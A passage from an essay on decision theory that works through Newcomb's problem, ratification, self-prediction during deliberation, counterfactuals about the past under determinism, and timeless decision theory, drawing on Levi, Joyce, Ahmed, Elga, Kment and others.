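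In Newcomb's problem, the counterpart of the craving is the agent's leaning towards one box or two. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, outlines how Eells thought this would work. An evidential agent first sees that one-boxing would be good news, so she becomes more confident that she will one-box, and therefore that the box is full. But once she has noticed her leaning, she already has the good news, and the act adds less and less to it. Eventually each act's value as news equals its value as a cause, and she takes both boxes.

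The agent's growing confidence in her choice is not enough to produce this result. Under EDT, she compares the chance that the box is full given each act, and at an accuracy of 0.99 those chances stay at 99 and 1 per cent however sure she is. Eells must also claim that her knowledge of her own leaning screens off her act from the prediction.

Whether it does so depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor measured your leaning and you know what she measured, you are like someone who knows she belongs to group A, and your act gives you no further evidence about the box. Tuesday's program, by contrast, also went through any change of mind that came after you noticed your leaning. Suppose the copy is perfect, with no randomness on either side, and after careful self-examination you think there is only one chance in a thousand that you will take one box. An evidential agent in your place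 still values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000. With a perfect copy, the act stops being evidence only when the agent is certain what she will do.

### Ratification

Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* is the classic statement of EDT, proposed a different remedy in its second edition of 1983. An agent should choose only acts that she would still endorse on the supposition that she had finally decided on them. Such acts are *ratifiable*. The test relies on a gap between deciding and acting: someone may decide to take one box and then, through a slip, take both. If dA is the final decision to do A, then A is ratifiable when, for every alternative B,

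EU(A | dA) ≥ EU(B | dA), where EU(B | dA) = Σ P(o | B, dA) · U(o)

Suppose the predictor is right about people's decisions 99 per cent of the time, and that slips are random events which she does not foresee. The test then gives these values:

| Final decision you suppose | Chance that the box is full | Taking one box | Taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| To take one box | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
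| To take both | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxing is ratifiable but one-boxing is not, because if you had decided to take one box, you would do better to slip and take both. In the smoking lesion case, only smoking is ratifiable. Once Susan has decided to abstain, smoking by accident would be no further sign of the lesion, and she would enjoy it.

An evidential agent who applies Jeffrey's test therefore smokes and two-boxes, as she would under the tickle defence. Yudkowsky and Soares describe both approaches as ways of reducing the agent's probability of one-boxing to zero, after which she cannot consider that option.

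The result for Newcomb's problem depends on whether the predictor forecasts your decision or your act. A slip between the two is an event in your nerves and muscles, and a good enough scan could reproduce it. If Tuesday's program slipped whenever you would, then taking both boxes after deciding to take one means that the program did the same and the opaque box is empty. Whichever decision you suppose you have made, taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000, so one-boxing is the only ratifiable choice. It is hard to see why, if you are rational, it should matter so much to you whether the simulation stopped just before or just after your hand moved.

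### How complete introspection can be

Both remedies assume that the agent can learn a great deal about her choice before she acts. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a case in which this is impossible. Researchers use a machine to predict what a man called Bob will do after he sees the prediction. Bob is determined to do the opposite, so either the prediction is wrong or he fails to rebel. The same problem arises without the machine if Bob is very good at forecasting his own actions and inclined to do the opposite of whatever he finally forecasts.

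Someone else could still predict Bob in secret. The predictor with the scan never tells you her forecast, so you can't deliberately act against it, and if you are contrary then the program is too. But when you forecast your own choice, you know the forecast and can act against it.

Sensible people can end up in Bob's position too. In the case known as Death in Damascus, a man believes that Death has predicted which of two cities he will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. As he becomes more confident that he will go to Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so he leans towards staying in Damascus. But that makes it more likely that Death is in Damascus, so he leans back towards Aleppo. If he uses the usual causal reasoning to try to avoid Death, thinking about any confident forecast of his own choice will undermine it.

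Newcomb's problem does not have this instability, at least for a causal agent, who takes both boxes whatever she expects to do. But she has to work through the problem before she knows this about herself, and by then she has decided.

### Whether deliberation crowds out prediction

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn hold that someone who is choosing between several acts should not assign a probability to any of them. Levi's slogan for this was "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz calls it the strong thesis; the weak thesis is only that she cannot be certain which act she will choose. Levi applies the strong thesis only to the choice a person is making now, and accepts that she can predict her later choices as she would predict anyone else's.

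When there is a copy, the strong thesis affects more than the agent's opinion of herself. If your choice is evidence about an event, then your probability for the event fixes a probability for your choice. In Newcomb's problem, the formula that Rabinowicz gives for this becomes

P(one-box) = [P(full) − P(full | two-box)] / [P(full | one-box) − P(full | two-box)]

If the predictor's accuracy is 0.99, someone who thinks the box is 89.2 per cent likely to be full must think she is 90 per cent likely to take one box. If deliberating prevents her from assigning a probability to her own choice, it also prevents her from assigning one to whether the box is full, and from having any opinion about how Tuesday's program probably chose. The causal calculation then has no value for p, but a causal agent doesn't need one here because two-boxing dominates.

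Rabinowicz mentions a similar difficulty for an absent-minded agent who cannot tell whether she has faced the same choice before. To decide well, she needs to estimate what she does on the other occasions. She knows that she decides the same way every time, so the estimate also applies to the present occasion. An agent who needs to estimate what her copy will do is in the same position.

### Betting on one's own act

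The main arguments for the strong thesis concern bets. Suppose you would be equally willing to buy or sell a $90 ticket that pays $200 if it rains. Your betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45, and many theorists take that number to be your probability of rain.

Spohn argued that no such number exists for an act that is up to you. If someone offers you a bet on your own act, you look only at the net gain, and you take the bet and do the act if the gain makes the act worth doing. In Rabinowicz's illustration, you would do the act only for a gain of more than $4. You would buy a bet that costs $10 and pays $15, because it leaves you $5 ahead, but refuse one that costs $4 and pays $6, because it leaves you only $2 ahead. The price is two thirds of the payment in both bets, so your willingness to bet does not depend on that ratio.

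Rabinowicz objects that this reasoning makes you certain that you will do the act once you have taken the bet. You can be certain of that only if you are certain that you will choose rationally, and the weak thesis rules out this kind of certainty about your own choice. He accepts a more cautious version of the argument, in which offering the bet makes the act more probable and so spoils the measurement. But he concludes only that betting rates do not always measure probabilities, which leaves open that you had a probability for the act before the offer.

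Levi's argument starts with a person who prefers act A to act B and is offered a bet that she will do A. She controls both the act and the bet, so she has four options: A or B, each with or without the bet. If she does A, she loses nothing by also taking the bet, even at a price equal to the whole stake, so her betting rate for A is 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will do A. Levi holds that an act is not open to you if you are certain that you will not do it. Only the best acts would then be open to her, and the rules of rational choice would have nothing to exclude. To avoid this result, Levi denies that she has probabilities for her own acts while she is deciding.

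Rabinowicz answers that being willing to do two things together does not make you willing to do one of them by itself. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but he will not accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Similarly, someone who doubts that she will do A may refuse an expensive bet on it. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that the case rules out this doubt, because "take the bet and do A" is by assumption an option she can carry out. If she considers the bet by itself and wonders whether she will do A, she is predicting the act rather than choosing it.

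That reply is fair to the case Levi describes. Both philosophers then agree that a person's bets cannot reveal her probability for an act while she is deciding whether to do it, but they still disagree about whether she has such a probability.

Levi also uses his reply to correct several readings of his view:

- He does not say that a deliberating agent contradicts herself if she assigns probabilities to her options. She can have them without incoherence, but they are "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned" because she should not use them to calculate expected values.
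- His betting argument depends on treating probabilities as betting rates. He always meant this condition, he writes, but admits that he had not stated it in the two places where he gave the argument. Even with it, what follows is that the rules of choice are idle, and he grants that someone could accept this without inconsistency.
- A deliberating agent can be certain of something about her choice, namely that she will choose exactly one of her options. What she must not do is rule out any particular option. Levi distinguishes this from giving an option probability zero, since some things with probability zero are still possible. If you toss a fair coin for ever, the probability that the proportion of heads fails to settle at one half is zero, but this could still happen.
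- Rabinowicz had objected that if two acts were equally good, Levi's argument would give each of them probability 1. Levi answers that it gives probability 1 only to the claim that she will do one or the other.

### Whether such probabilities have a use

Spohn has a simpler argument, which he told Rabinowicz makes the strong thesis so plausible. You choose the act you like best, however probable it is, so its probability has no role in your decision.

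Rabinowicz replies that this would show at most that the probability has no use in deliberation. Suppose you had good evidence yesterday that you would choose A today. Beginning to deliberate neither removes nor refutes that evidence, so it is unclear why you should drop the estimate. He also thinks the estimate can help. You may sensibly spend little time on an unattractive option you are very unlikely to choose, and the man who met Death in Damascus keeps changing his mind because his probabilities keep changing. Spohn answers that these points concern the process of deliberation, which decision theory does not describe.

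James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, gives the probabilities a larger role in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002). He agrees that they should not help to justify an act, since "I will probably do this, so I should" is a bad argument, but he thinks we need them to explain how a decision comes about. In the right conditions, a belief about what you are deciding is self-fulfilling, so if you become convinced that you have decided to do A, then you have. Liu and Price (2019) quote his account of the process in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. As A comes to look better than the alternative, your confidence that you will decide on A rises, and when that confidence reaches certainty, you have made your decision. This would be wishful thinking about almost any other subject, but here the belief helps to make itself true, so you have evidence for it at every stage.

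In a later paper, *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) describes a related principle he calls evidential autonomy, under which a person who is deliberating may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. He uses it against Jeffrey, who had come to doubt that someone in a Newcomb problem, with such strong evidence about her own behaviour, could see herself as choosing freely. Joyce argues that she can, because by deciding she creates new evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation between her act and the state of the world. He concludes that Newcomb problems are real decisions and that EDT gets them wrong.

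The argument works better for a gene than for a copy. A correlation between genes and careers comes from people who decided earlier, and you can reasonably think that your own deliberation makes the correlation a poor guide to your case. But when your confidence in taking one box rises on Wednesday, you know that the simulated you became more confident at the same point on Tuesday. The simulated you also created whatever evidence you create by deciding. If Joyce is right about how people decide, you gradually learn what the copy did as you make up your mind, and you learn nothing more when you reach for the box.

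Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the strong thesis. If it were true, people would lose some of their probabilities every time they deliberated, and he thinks such gaps would damage basic parts of probability theory, including the usual rule for updating on evidence. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, quote two of his examples. In the first, you think in the afternoon that there is a 50 per cent chance you will order red wine with dinner. The thesis implies that this probability vanishes when you start deciding at seven, although you have learned nothing relevant. In the second, you study an unnamed person's situation, form a view of what they will probably choose, and then find out that the person is you. Hájek finds it odd that this discovery should make you lose your view. He also points out that you usually know more about your own intentions than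 any onlooker does.

Liu and Price think that gaps like these are harmless and common. They imagine that Miss Marple is 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she finds new evidence, and she spends the afternoon working out what it means. During that time it would be misleading to say that she is still 75 per cent confident, but she has no new figure yet. A person who is deciding what to do is likewise between opinions, because she is updating her view of what she will do. One could insist that Miss Marple keeps her old figure until she replaces it, but Liu and Price regard this as a choice about how to use the word "credence".

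Liu and Price also trace the dispute between Levi and Joyce to a difference in definitions. Frank Ramsey, who set out the betting approach in 1926, defined a person's degree of belief by the gambles she would choose. On that definition, she cannot have a degree of belief about a choice while she is making it. But the definition is easy to change. Suppose the agent's phone has a digital assistant that tracks her habits and estimates what she will do next. If we count the phone as part of the agent, she has probabilities for her current acts. Joyce makes a less artificial change by counting a half-formed intention as a kind of belief, which Ramsey did not. Levi and Joyce both accept that deciding is different from finding out, and Liu and Price conclude that little beyond the definition is at stake between them.

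In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova replies to Hájek with a view between the two sides, using an example from the philosopher Berislav Marušić. Someone who has kept about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions is thinking of training for a marathon. Someone else has a 30 per cent chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first person would be wrong to treat her 30 per cent like a lottery chance, because whether she keeps training is up to her. Knowing the figure is still useful because she can see from it that she may need help to keep going, just as knowing how hard it is to quit can help a smoker choose a good time to try.

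Tuesday's program has already made its choice, just as a past lottery has already been drawn, but it chose by going through the same deliberation you are in the middle of now. It therefore fits neither case neatly.

### What the evidential calculation needs

If a deliberating agent has no probabilities for her acts, EDT seems to be in trouble, because textbooks define the conditional probability of an outcome as

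P(outcome | act) = P(outcome and act) / P(act)

and the bottom of the fraction is missing. Spohn himself suggested a way out, which Rabinowicz also accepts. The agent can have a conditional probability without having both parts of the fraction. You can have a firm opinion about how likely you are to get wet if you go out without an umbrella, and no opinion about how likely you are to do that. Jeffrey's original theory assigns probabilities to acts along with everything else, so it would need revising, but the rule "choose the act that would be the best news" would survive.

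Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem if deliberation crowds out prediction, the thesis that you cannot assign probabilities to your own choices while deliberating. He reads the predictor's reliability as the chance that people choose one box given that she predicted it. To get from this to the chance that she predicted one box given that you choose it, you need to know how likely she was to make each prediction. But then you could work out how likely you are to make each choice, which the thesis rules out.

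This difficulty disappears if the story gives the predictor's record in the other direction, as the share of one-boxers and the share of two-boxers whom the predictor got right. The evidential calculation uses only those two numbers. An agent who accepts figures in both directions, however, commits herself to a probability for her own act. If she believes that the prediction and the choice match 99 per cent of the time given either choice, and also 99 per cent of the time given either prediction, then the probability that she takes one box must be exactly one half.

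### Acts of probability zero

The fraction causes a worse problem when P(act) is zero, because it is then undefined. EDT in its standard form therefore leaves out any act that the agent is certain she will not perform. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a choice between $1 and $100, an evidential agent who is certain that she will take the $1 cannot calculate the value of taking the $100, so she takes the $1, and her certainty turns out to be correct. Spohn identified the general problem in 1977: such an agent will do anything at all if she is already certain that she will do it. In Newcomb's problem, for example, she takes one box only if she is not already certain that she will take both.

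Defenders of EDT usually reply that nobody is ever quite certain what she will do, if only because a cosmic ray might strike her brain and make her take the other bill. Yudkowsky and Soares designed the *cosmic ray problem* to show that this small doubt is not enough. The agent again chooses between $1 and $100, but there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would. If it does, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

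Suppose she is certain that she would take the $1 unless a ray hit her. Both acts now have a probability above zero, so she can evaluate both. Because she takes the $100 only if a ray has hit her, taking it would mean a loss of $900, so she takes the $1.

The trap depends on how sure she is. Let e be the chance of a ray and s her probability that she would take the $100 if no ray intervened. Then

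P(ray | takes $100) = (1 − s)e / [s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e]

With e at one in a million, the values are as follows:

| Her probability s of choosing the $100 | Chance of a ray, given that she takes the $100 | Value of taking $100 | Value of taking $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −$900 | $1 |
| 5 in a million | about 0.17 | about −$67 | about $1 |
| 10 in a million | about 0.09 | about $9 | about $1 |
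| 0.5 | 1 in a million | just under $100 | just under $1 |
| 1 | 0 | $100 | −$999 |

She takes the $1 only if s is below about nine in a million. An agent with an even slightly open mind about her choice takes the $100, so the problem doesn't affect ordinary people. It is still a fault in the theory, because an agent who does have the problem cannot reason her way out of it. She expects to take the $1, and introspection only confirms this. She concludes that taking the $100 would be a symptom of a ray, so she takes the $1.

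Ratification does not help her choose either, because both acts are ratifiable. If she supposes that she has decided on the $1, taking the $100 would mean that a ray had hit her, so she endorses the $1. If she supposes that she has decided on the $100, she endorses the $100 for the same reason.

A causal agent avoids this difficulty. She treats the chance of a ray as independent of her choice, so she takes the $100. If you tell her that she only takes the $100 when a ray has hit her, she still takes it, which proves you wrong.

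Evidential autonomy would also help the evidential agent. If she may ignore her evidence that she is about to take the $1, she can treat both choices as open and find that the $100 is better. It does not help in another case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, in which a truthful blackmailer words a letter so that, for anyone who receives it, paying proves that her house has no termites and refusing proves that it does. This holds for any probability of paying between zero and one, so an evidential agent pays even if she knows all her own desires, unless she is already certain that she will refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares report Joyce's objection to saving EDT through such certainty: if someone else has to find the best act first and then convince the agent that she will choose it, EDT did not guide her to it.

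## Whether the past would have been different

Evidential decision theory treats your choice on Wednesday as evidence of what the program chose on Tuesday. The connection can also be stated as a counterfactual: if you had chosen otherwise on Wednesday, the program would have chosen otherwise on Tuesday. If that counterfactual is true, and if it may guide action, even a causal agent might take one box. The advice of Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT depends on which counterfactuals of this kind are true.

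### Two readings of the conditional

Suppose a friend phones you whenever she passes an exam, and never when she fails. Her results came out this morning, and she failed, so she has not phoned. You might reason from the call back to its cause and say, "If she had phoned, she would have passed." Or you might keep the morning's result fixed, imagine a call, and say, "If she had phoned, she would have had bad news." Both remarks make sense. The first is a *backtracking* conditional, in which a different present would imply a different past.

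Lewis held that conditionals do not ordinarily backtrack. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* summarises the account Lewis published in 1979. To find out what would have happened if you had acted differently, you consider the possible worlds most like ours in which you do act differently. Those worlds match ours until shortly before the act, then diverge from it smoothly, and afterwards obey our laws of nature. If our laws are deterministic, the state of the world at one time and the laws together fix everything that happens later, so the divergence requires a small violation of the laws, which Lewis called a miracle. For example, a few extra neurons might fire, leading you to take one box instead of two.

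On this reading, if you took both boxes on Wednesday, taking one instead would not have changed what Tuesday's program did. It would still have taken both, and the predictor would have been wrong despite having a perfect copy of you. A causal agent who uses Lewis's conditionals therefore takes both boxes. If she used backtracking conditionals instead, she would calculate the same values as an evidential agent and take one.

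The philosopher Terence Horgan argued in 1981 that someone facing Newcomb's boxes should use the backtracking reading of conditionals. Conditionals are vague because they depend on which similarities between worlds matter most. Horgan gave priority to the predictor being right, so the nearest world in which you take one box is one where she foresaw it and filled the box. His reason was practical, since you are almost certain that she will turn out to have been right, whatever you do. A two-boxer who holds the contents of the box fixed when comparing the two acts must give weight to a world in which she was wrong.

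This will not persuade a committed two-boxer, who can accept all of Horgan's conditionals and still think them the wrong ones to act on. "If she had phoned, she would have passed" is true in a sense, but it gives your friend no reason to phone you in the hope of passing. Determinism creates a problem for the two-boxer's own reading too. As Schwarz (2014) explains in *Decision-making under determinism*, an agent has no causal control over the past or the laws of nature, so if she reasons causally she should hold both fixed. But if the laws are deterministic, they and the distant past together logically settle what she will do, so she cannot hold both fixed and also consider different choices.

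### Betting on the Past

Ahmed turned this problem into a bet. In Kment's version, you must either raise your arm or keep it down, and you are certain that determinism is true. Let P be the proposition that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the laws, guarantees that you keep your arm down. The payoffs are:

| Your choice | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
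| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

Raising her arm pays an agent $9 more than keeping it down in each column, and she can't influence which column she is in. If she is a causal agent and her probability for P is p, she values raising her arm at 11p − 1 dollars and keeping it down at 11p − 10 dollars. At p = 0.9, these values are $8.90 and −$0.10, so she raises it.

But only two of the four outcomes can happen. If you raise your arm, yesterday's state did not guarantee that you would keep it down, so P is false and you lose $1. If you keep it down, P is true and you win $1. The causal agent values raising her arm at $8.90, even though she knows it will lose her a dollar. In *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*, Ahmed (2014) concludes that this refutes CDT, because CDT recommends a bet the agent is certain to lose over one she is certain to win.

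The case resembles Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, but the two-boxer loses some of her usual answers. She cannot say that somebody studied people's characters and rewarded the irrational ones, because there is no predictor. She also cannot point to the occasional person who takes both boxes and finds the million, because nobody ever raises an arm and wins $10. After raising her arm and losing a dollar, she can still say that P was false all along and that keeping her arm down would have cost her $10. On Lewis's reading of the conditional she is right, although everyone who does keep their arm down wins a dollar.

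In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed concludes that any deliberating agent should see herself as choosing between whole worlds, which differ in their pasts as well as their futures, rather than between futures that share one past, as we tend to picture it. The differences in the past are usually microscopic and nobody cares about them, but in this bet they determine who gets paid.

You can accept a version of this without accepting EDT. Cian Dorr argues that if you had acted differently in a deterministic world, the laws would have been the same and the past would have been different. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* points out that a causal theory using such conditionals gives the answers Ahmed wants. It does not follow that Tuesday's program would have chosen otherwise, because, as Kment notes, the differences in the past might be very small. A slightly different arrangement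 of particles might be enough to produce a stray signal in your nerves on Wednesday without changing the program's choice on Tuesday.

Kment also shows that a causal agent who lets the past vary will lose a slightly different bet. This one is on whether the laws guarantee that she keeps her arm down in any universe that was in state S at noon yesterday, where S names the state the universe was actually in then. Because S names one particular state, if the laws would have been the same whatever she did, the answer would have been the same too. So a causal agent who uses Dorr's conditionals raises her arm and loses her dollar. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, tries to avoid choosing between varying the laws and varying the past, with an account on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions of the universe would have been different.

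### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, tries to show that every theory in a wide class faces objections, so that replacing one theory in the class with another won't avoid them. In all of these theories, which include EDT and the main versions of CDT, an agent calculates the expected utility of an act by supposing that she performs it and revising her probabilities accordingly.

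Elga considers two decisions in which you can raise your hand or keep it down. Your probabilities are the same in both, and you are more than 50 per cent confident of D, the claim that a certain deterministic theory gives the true laws of nature.

- **Betting on the laws.** Raising your hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D. You care only about being right. Since your evidence favours D, it seems obvious that you should raise your hand.
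- **Newcomb on the past.** Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand now. You receive M if H is true, and a smaller sum T if you keep your hand down. You have no influence on H, so by the reasoning that favours two boxes you should keep your hand down.

If D is true, you raise your hand exactly when H is true. That rules out two combinations, which get probability zero below. The letters there stand for whatever probabilities a theory assigns to the other combinations.

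| What you suppose | H and D | H, but not D | D, but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| You keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

In the bet on the laws, being right is worth one unit of value, so endorsing D is worth a and denying it is worth d + f. You should raise your hand only if a is greater than d + f, and therefore greater than d.

In the Newcomb case, raising your hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T. A two-boxer must prefer to keep it down however small T is compared with M. This is possible only if d is at least as large as a + b, and therefore at least as large as a. But the bet on the laws required a to be greater than d, so no theory of this form can give both answers.

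A causal agent who uses Lewis's conditionals gets the bet on the laws wrong. Suppose D is true and you endorse it. If you had denied it, a small miracle would have occurred, making D false, so your denial would also have been correct. By this reasoning, denying D is never a worse bet than endorsing it, however good the evidence for D.

Elga discusses ways to give up each of the assumptions and, as a causal decision theorist, wishes he did not have to choose. One way out is to deny that these are real decisions. Joyce proposed something like this in a review of Ahmed's book. He argued that if determinism is true, only one of your options is possible, so you should consider only the cases in which it is false. Kment replies with another bet. Suppose you are very confident, but not certain, that determinism is true. Betting on it pays $1,000,000 if you are right and nothing if you are wrong.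 Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, you should bet against determinism, because that bet pays more if determinism is false.

### Fusco: the prizes change the probabilities

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) accepts Elga's algebra but denies that it refutes CDT. Elga uses the same probabilities for both decisions. Fusco replies that an agent may start with the same probabilities in both but have different ones by the time she acts, because the prizes affect what she expects to do.

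In her example, you live in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 for you in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go. At first you are 75 per cent confident that you will stay. If we treat the predictor as perfect, a causal agent values staying at $7.50 and going at $3.75. But if you get on the bus, you become more confident that the money is in Secaucus, and when you arrive, you think that going was worth $15 and staying nothing. If you stay, you end up equally sure that staying was better.

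In the philosopher Brian Skyrms's theory of deliberation, an agent gradually becomes more confident of whichever act currently looks better, so the agent in this case stays in Hoboken. Fusco would also allow the agent to go to Secaucus, because Fusco requires only that the act be ratifiable, as Jeffrey did, though she uses causal values.

She applies this to Elga's two decisions. In the bet on the laws, you become confident that you will raise your hand, and therefore that H is true. In the Newcomb case, you become confident that you will keep it down, and that H is false. You then act on different probabilities in the two cases, but Elga's contradiction requires the same probabilities in both. If you face both decisions at once, the prizes add up. When k, the prize for being right about D, is greater than T, keeping your hand down no longer pays more in every case, so there is no dominance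 argument for it.

This blocks the step from the same starting probabilities to the same final ones. It is less clear that the final probabilities support the right acts. Suppose you are 90 per cent confident of D and have become certain that you will raise your hand. Endorsing D is then worth 0.9. To value denying it, you have to suppose that you keep your hand down. You now think it 90 per cent likely that H and D are both true, and if they are, keeping your hand down is impossible. If you hold the past fixed, D must be false in those cases, so denying it would have been correct and is also worth at least 0.9. Endorsing D comes out better only if you let the past vary. But in the Newcomb case you have to hold the past fixed, because otherwise raising your hand looks like a way to get M. Fusco says her approach doesn't require her to decide whether the past or the laws would have been different.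 But she seems to need the past to vary in one case and stay fixed in the other to get both of Elga's answers.

### Kment: assume that the act is possible

Kment changes CDT itself. He thinks an agent should hold fixed every fact that her decision does not affect, including the laws and the past. She should therefore value each act on the assumption that those facts leave it possible. In Betting on the Past, if raising your arm is possible, yesterday's state did not guarantee that you would keep it down, so raising it loses $1. If keeping it down is possible, P is true and keeping it down wins $1, so on Kment's view you should keep it down.

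Write ◇a for the claim that the facts you do not affect leave act a possible, and Det for the claim that they settle whether you do a. Kment shows that the value of a is then

U(a) = P(Det | ◇a) × (its EDT value given Det) + P(not Det | ◇a) × (its CDT value given not Det)

An agent who is certain that the past and the laws settle her choice follows EDT, and one who is certain that they do not follows CDT. In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor you trust to be right 99 per cent of the time and an even chance that the box is full, the values are:

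| What you are certain of | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| The past and the laws settle your choice | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| They leave both choices possible | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The sudden change between the rows looks odd. Suppose you think the past makes one of the acts 99 per cent likely, though you do not know which. If you raise that figure to 99.9 per cent, 99.99 per cent and so on, the values stay at $500,000 and $501,000. They jump to $990,000 and $11,000 only when you conclude that the past settles your choice completely. Kment replies that the relevant probabilities jump as well. While both acts are possible, you learn nothing about the box by assuming that one of them is possible. Once the past settles your choice, only the act you will do is possible, so you can infer from the same assumption what you will do.

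His reply explains the jump, but the theory still makes the right choice depend heavily on physics. Suppose you are unsure whether the past settles your choice, and think you are equally likely to take one box or both. With the figures in the table, Kment's formula favours one-boxing if you think there is more than about a 0.2 per cent chance that the past settles your choice. Under the theory, someone who is certain that random events in her brain leave her choice open should take both boxes, while someone who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that her choice is settled should take one, even though they face the same predictor with the same record.

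On Kment's theory, a conditional can also be true without being one you should act on. He can agree with Lewis that Tuesday's program would have done the same whatever you did, and still recommend taking one box if you are certain of determinism. In his view, that conditional should not guide you in that case, because it describes a world in which the laws are different.

### Twins at two whiteboards

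The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues against causal decision theory (CDT) with a thought experiment in which you are a deterministic program that wants money only for itself. Someone makes a perfect copy of you, moves it far away, and gives both of you exactly the same inputs: a room, a whiteboard, and some markers. Each of you can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for yourself.

Your twin writes on his whiteboard whatever you write on yours. He may be light-years away, too far for any signal to reach him before he writes. If someone offered you ten million dollars to make the two boards different, you would fail. The two of you will also make the same choice about the money, so you will either both get a million or both get a thousand. Carlsmith thinks it would be crazy to take the thousand.

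A causal agent who is 99 per cent sure that her twin will take the thousand values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. But cooperating always brings a million, so she cannot average $10,000 by cooperating. The $10,000 figure is misleading in the same way as the $8.90 in Betting on the Past.

Carlsmith says that you "control" what your twin writes, and that you can control the past in the same sense. Suppose someone stored your state on Monday and you make a choice on Friday. If you then run the stored copy with the same inputs, it will choose what you chose. Your choice has not changed Monday, because nothing about that day was first one way and then another. But in a deterministic world you cannot change the future in that sense either, and we still say that people control whether they have lunch. Carlsmith finds control over the past no more puzzling than this ordinary control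 over the future.

The comparison answers the objection that nobody can control what is already fixed. It does not show that control without causation should count when you decide, because a causal decision theorist can reply that your choice causes your lunch but nothing on Monday. Carlsmith's better argument is that outcomes in which the twins choose differently from each other cannot happen.

Nate Soares agrees with Carlsmith about what to do, but he thinks the decision procedure does the controlling, not the person. A predictor may be able to tell that you will take one box without knowing what you would draw on a whiteboard, because she has reproduced only the small part of you that solves simple choice problems. That procedure ran in her laboratory and runs again in you, and each run affects only what comes after it. Soares compares this to two calculations that share a step. If you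 bet on whether 7 divides 1331, and someone else later checks the same thing as part of a longer calculation, it would be odd to say that the longer calculation controlled your bet.

Much of this is a choice of words. Carlsmith accepts that Soares's way of talking is coherent, and either could adopt the other's terms without acting differently. A two-boxer could also accept that you "control" your twin in Carlsmith's sense, and that he would have chosen otherwise, in the backtracking sense, if you had, and still take the thousand. The dispute about whether cooperating is worth $1,000,000 or $10,000 is substantive, because the answer determines what the agent does.

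Soares's amendment also affects which other agents you have this kind of control over. If it requires a copy of your whole mind, you hardly ever have it. If a shared decision procedure is enough, you have it over a stranger who thinks through a simple choice as you do, even if her drawings would look nothing like yours, but not over someone with all your memories who decides by a different rule. To use the idea, an agent needs a way to tell when two systems are running the same procedure.

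## Choosing the output of a computation that others also run

Soares says the decision procedure does the controlling, which is close to the idea behind timeless decision theory (TDT). An agent who follows TDT represents her decision procedure as a separate element in her model of the world.

### One node for a computation

In Pearl's causal diagrams, nodes stand for things that can vary, and arrows run from each thing to whatever it helps to determine. In a causal agent's diagram of the Wednesday case, arrows run from the state of her brain on Monday to Tuesday's program and to her act. To evaluate one-boxing, she sets the act and follows the arrows forward from it. None of them leads to the opaque box, so its contents stay the same.

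*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) adds a node to the causal graph for the output of an abstract computation. The node stands for the answer to a question, such as what this way of deciding yields for these two boxes, no matter who works it out or when. Until you finish deciding, you can be uncertain about the answer, just as you can be uncertain about the result of a long sum. One arrow runs from this node to Tuesday's program, and through it to the prediction and the box. Another runs to your act on Wednesday. If you suppose that the output is "one box", you therefore suppose both that you take one box and that the box is full. No arrow runs from Wednesday back to Tuesday, so the theory doesn't need a signal that travels back in time.

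Nozick had asked one-boxers what makes Newcomb's problem different from cases like that of the would-be academic. Yudkowsky answers with an example about chewing gum. A gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which helps to prevent the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of those who chew gum die of an abscess, compared with 99 per cent of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Chewing gum is therefore a bad sign, but it does you good whether or not you have the gene. (He also gives 90 per cent as the death rate among all gum-chewers, which is impossible if neither group's rate is that high, but nothing depends on it.)

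Suppose a causal agent can bind herself in advance. Before Monday's scan, she would bind herself to take one box, because the scan would detect her resolution and the predictor would fill the box. She would not bind herself to give up gum, because a resolution cannot remove a gene. The two problems therefore differ even by her own standards. This does not yet show that she should take one box on Wednesday if she made no resolution, since binding herself affects the box only if she does it before the scan.

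### Two calculators

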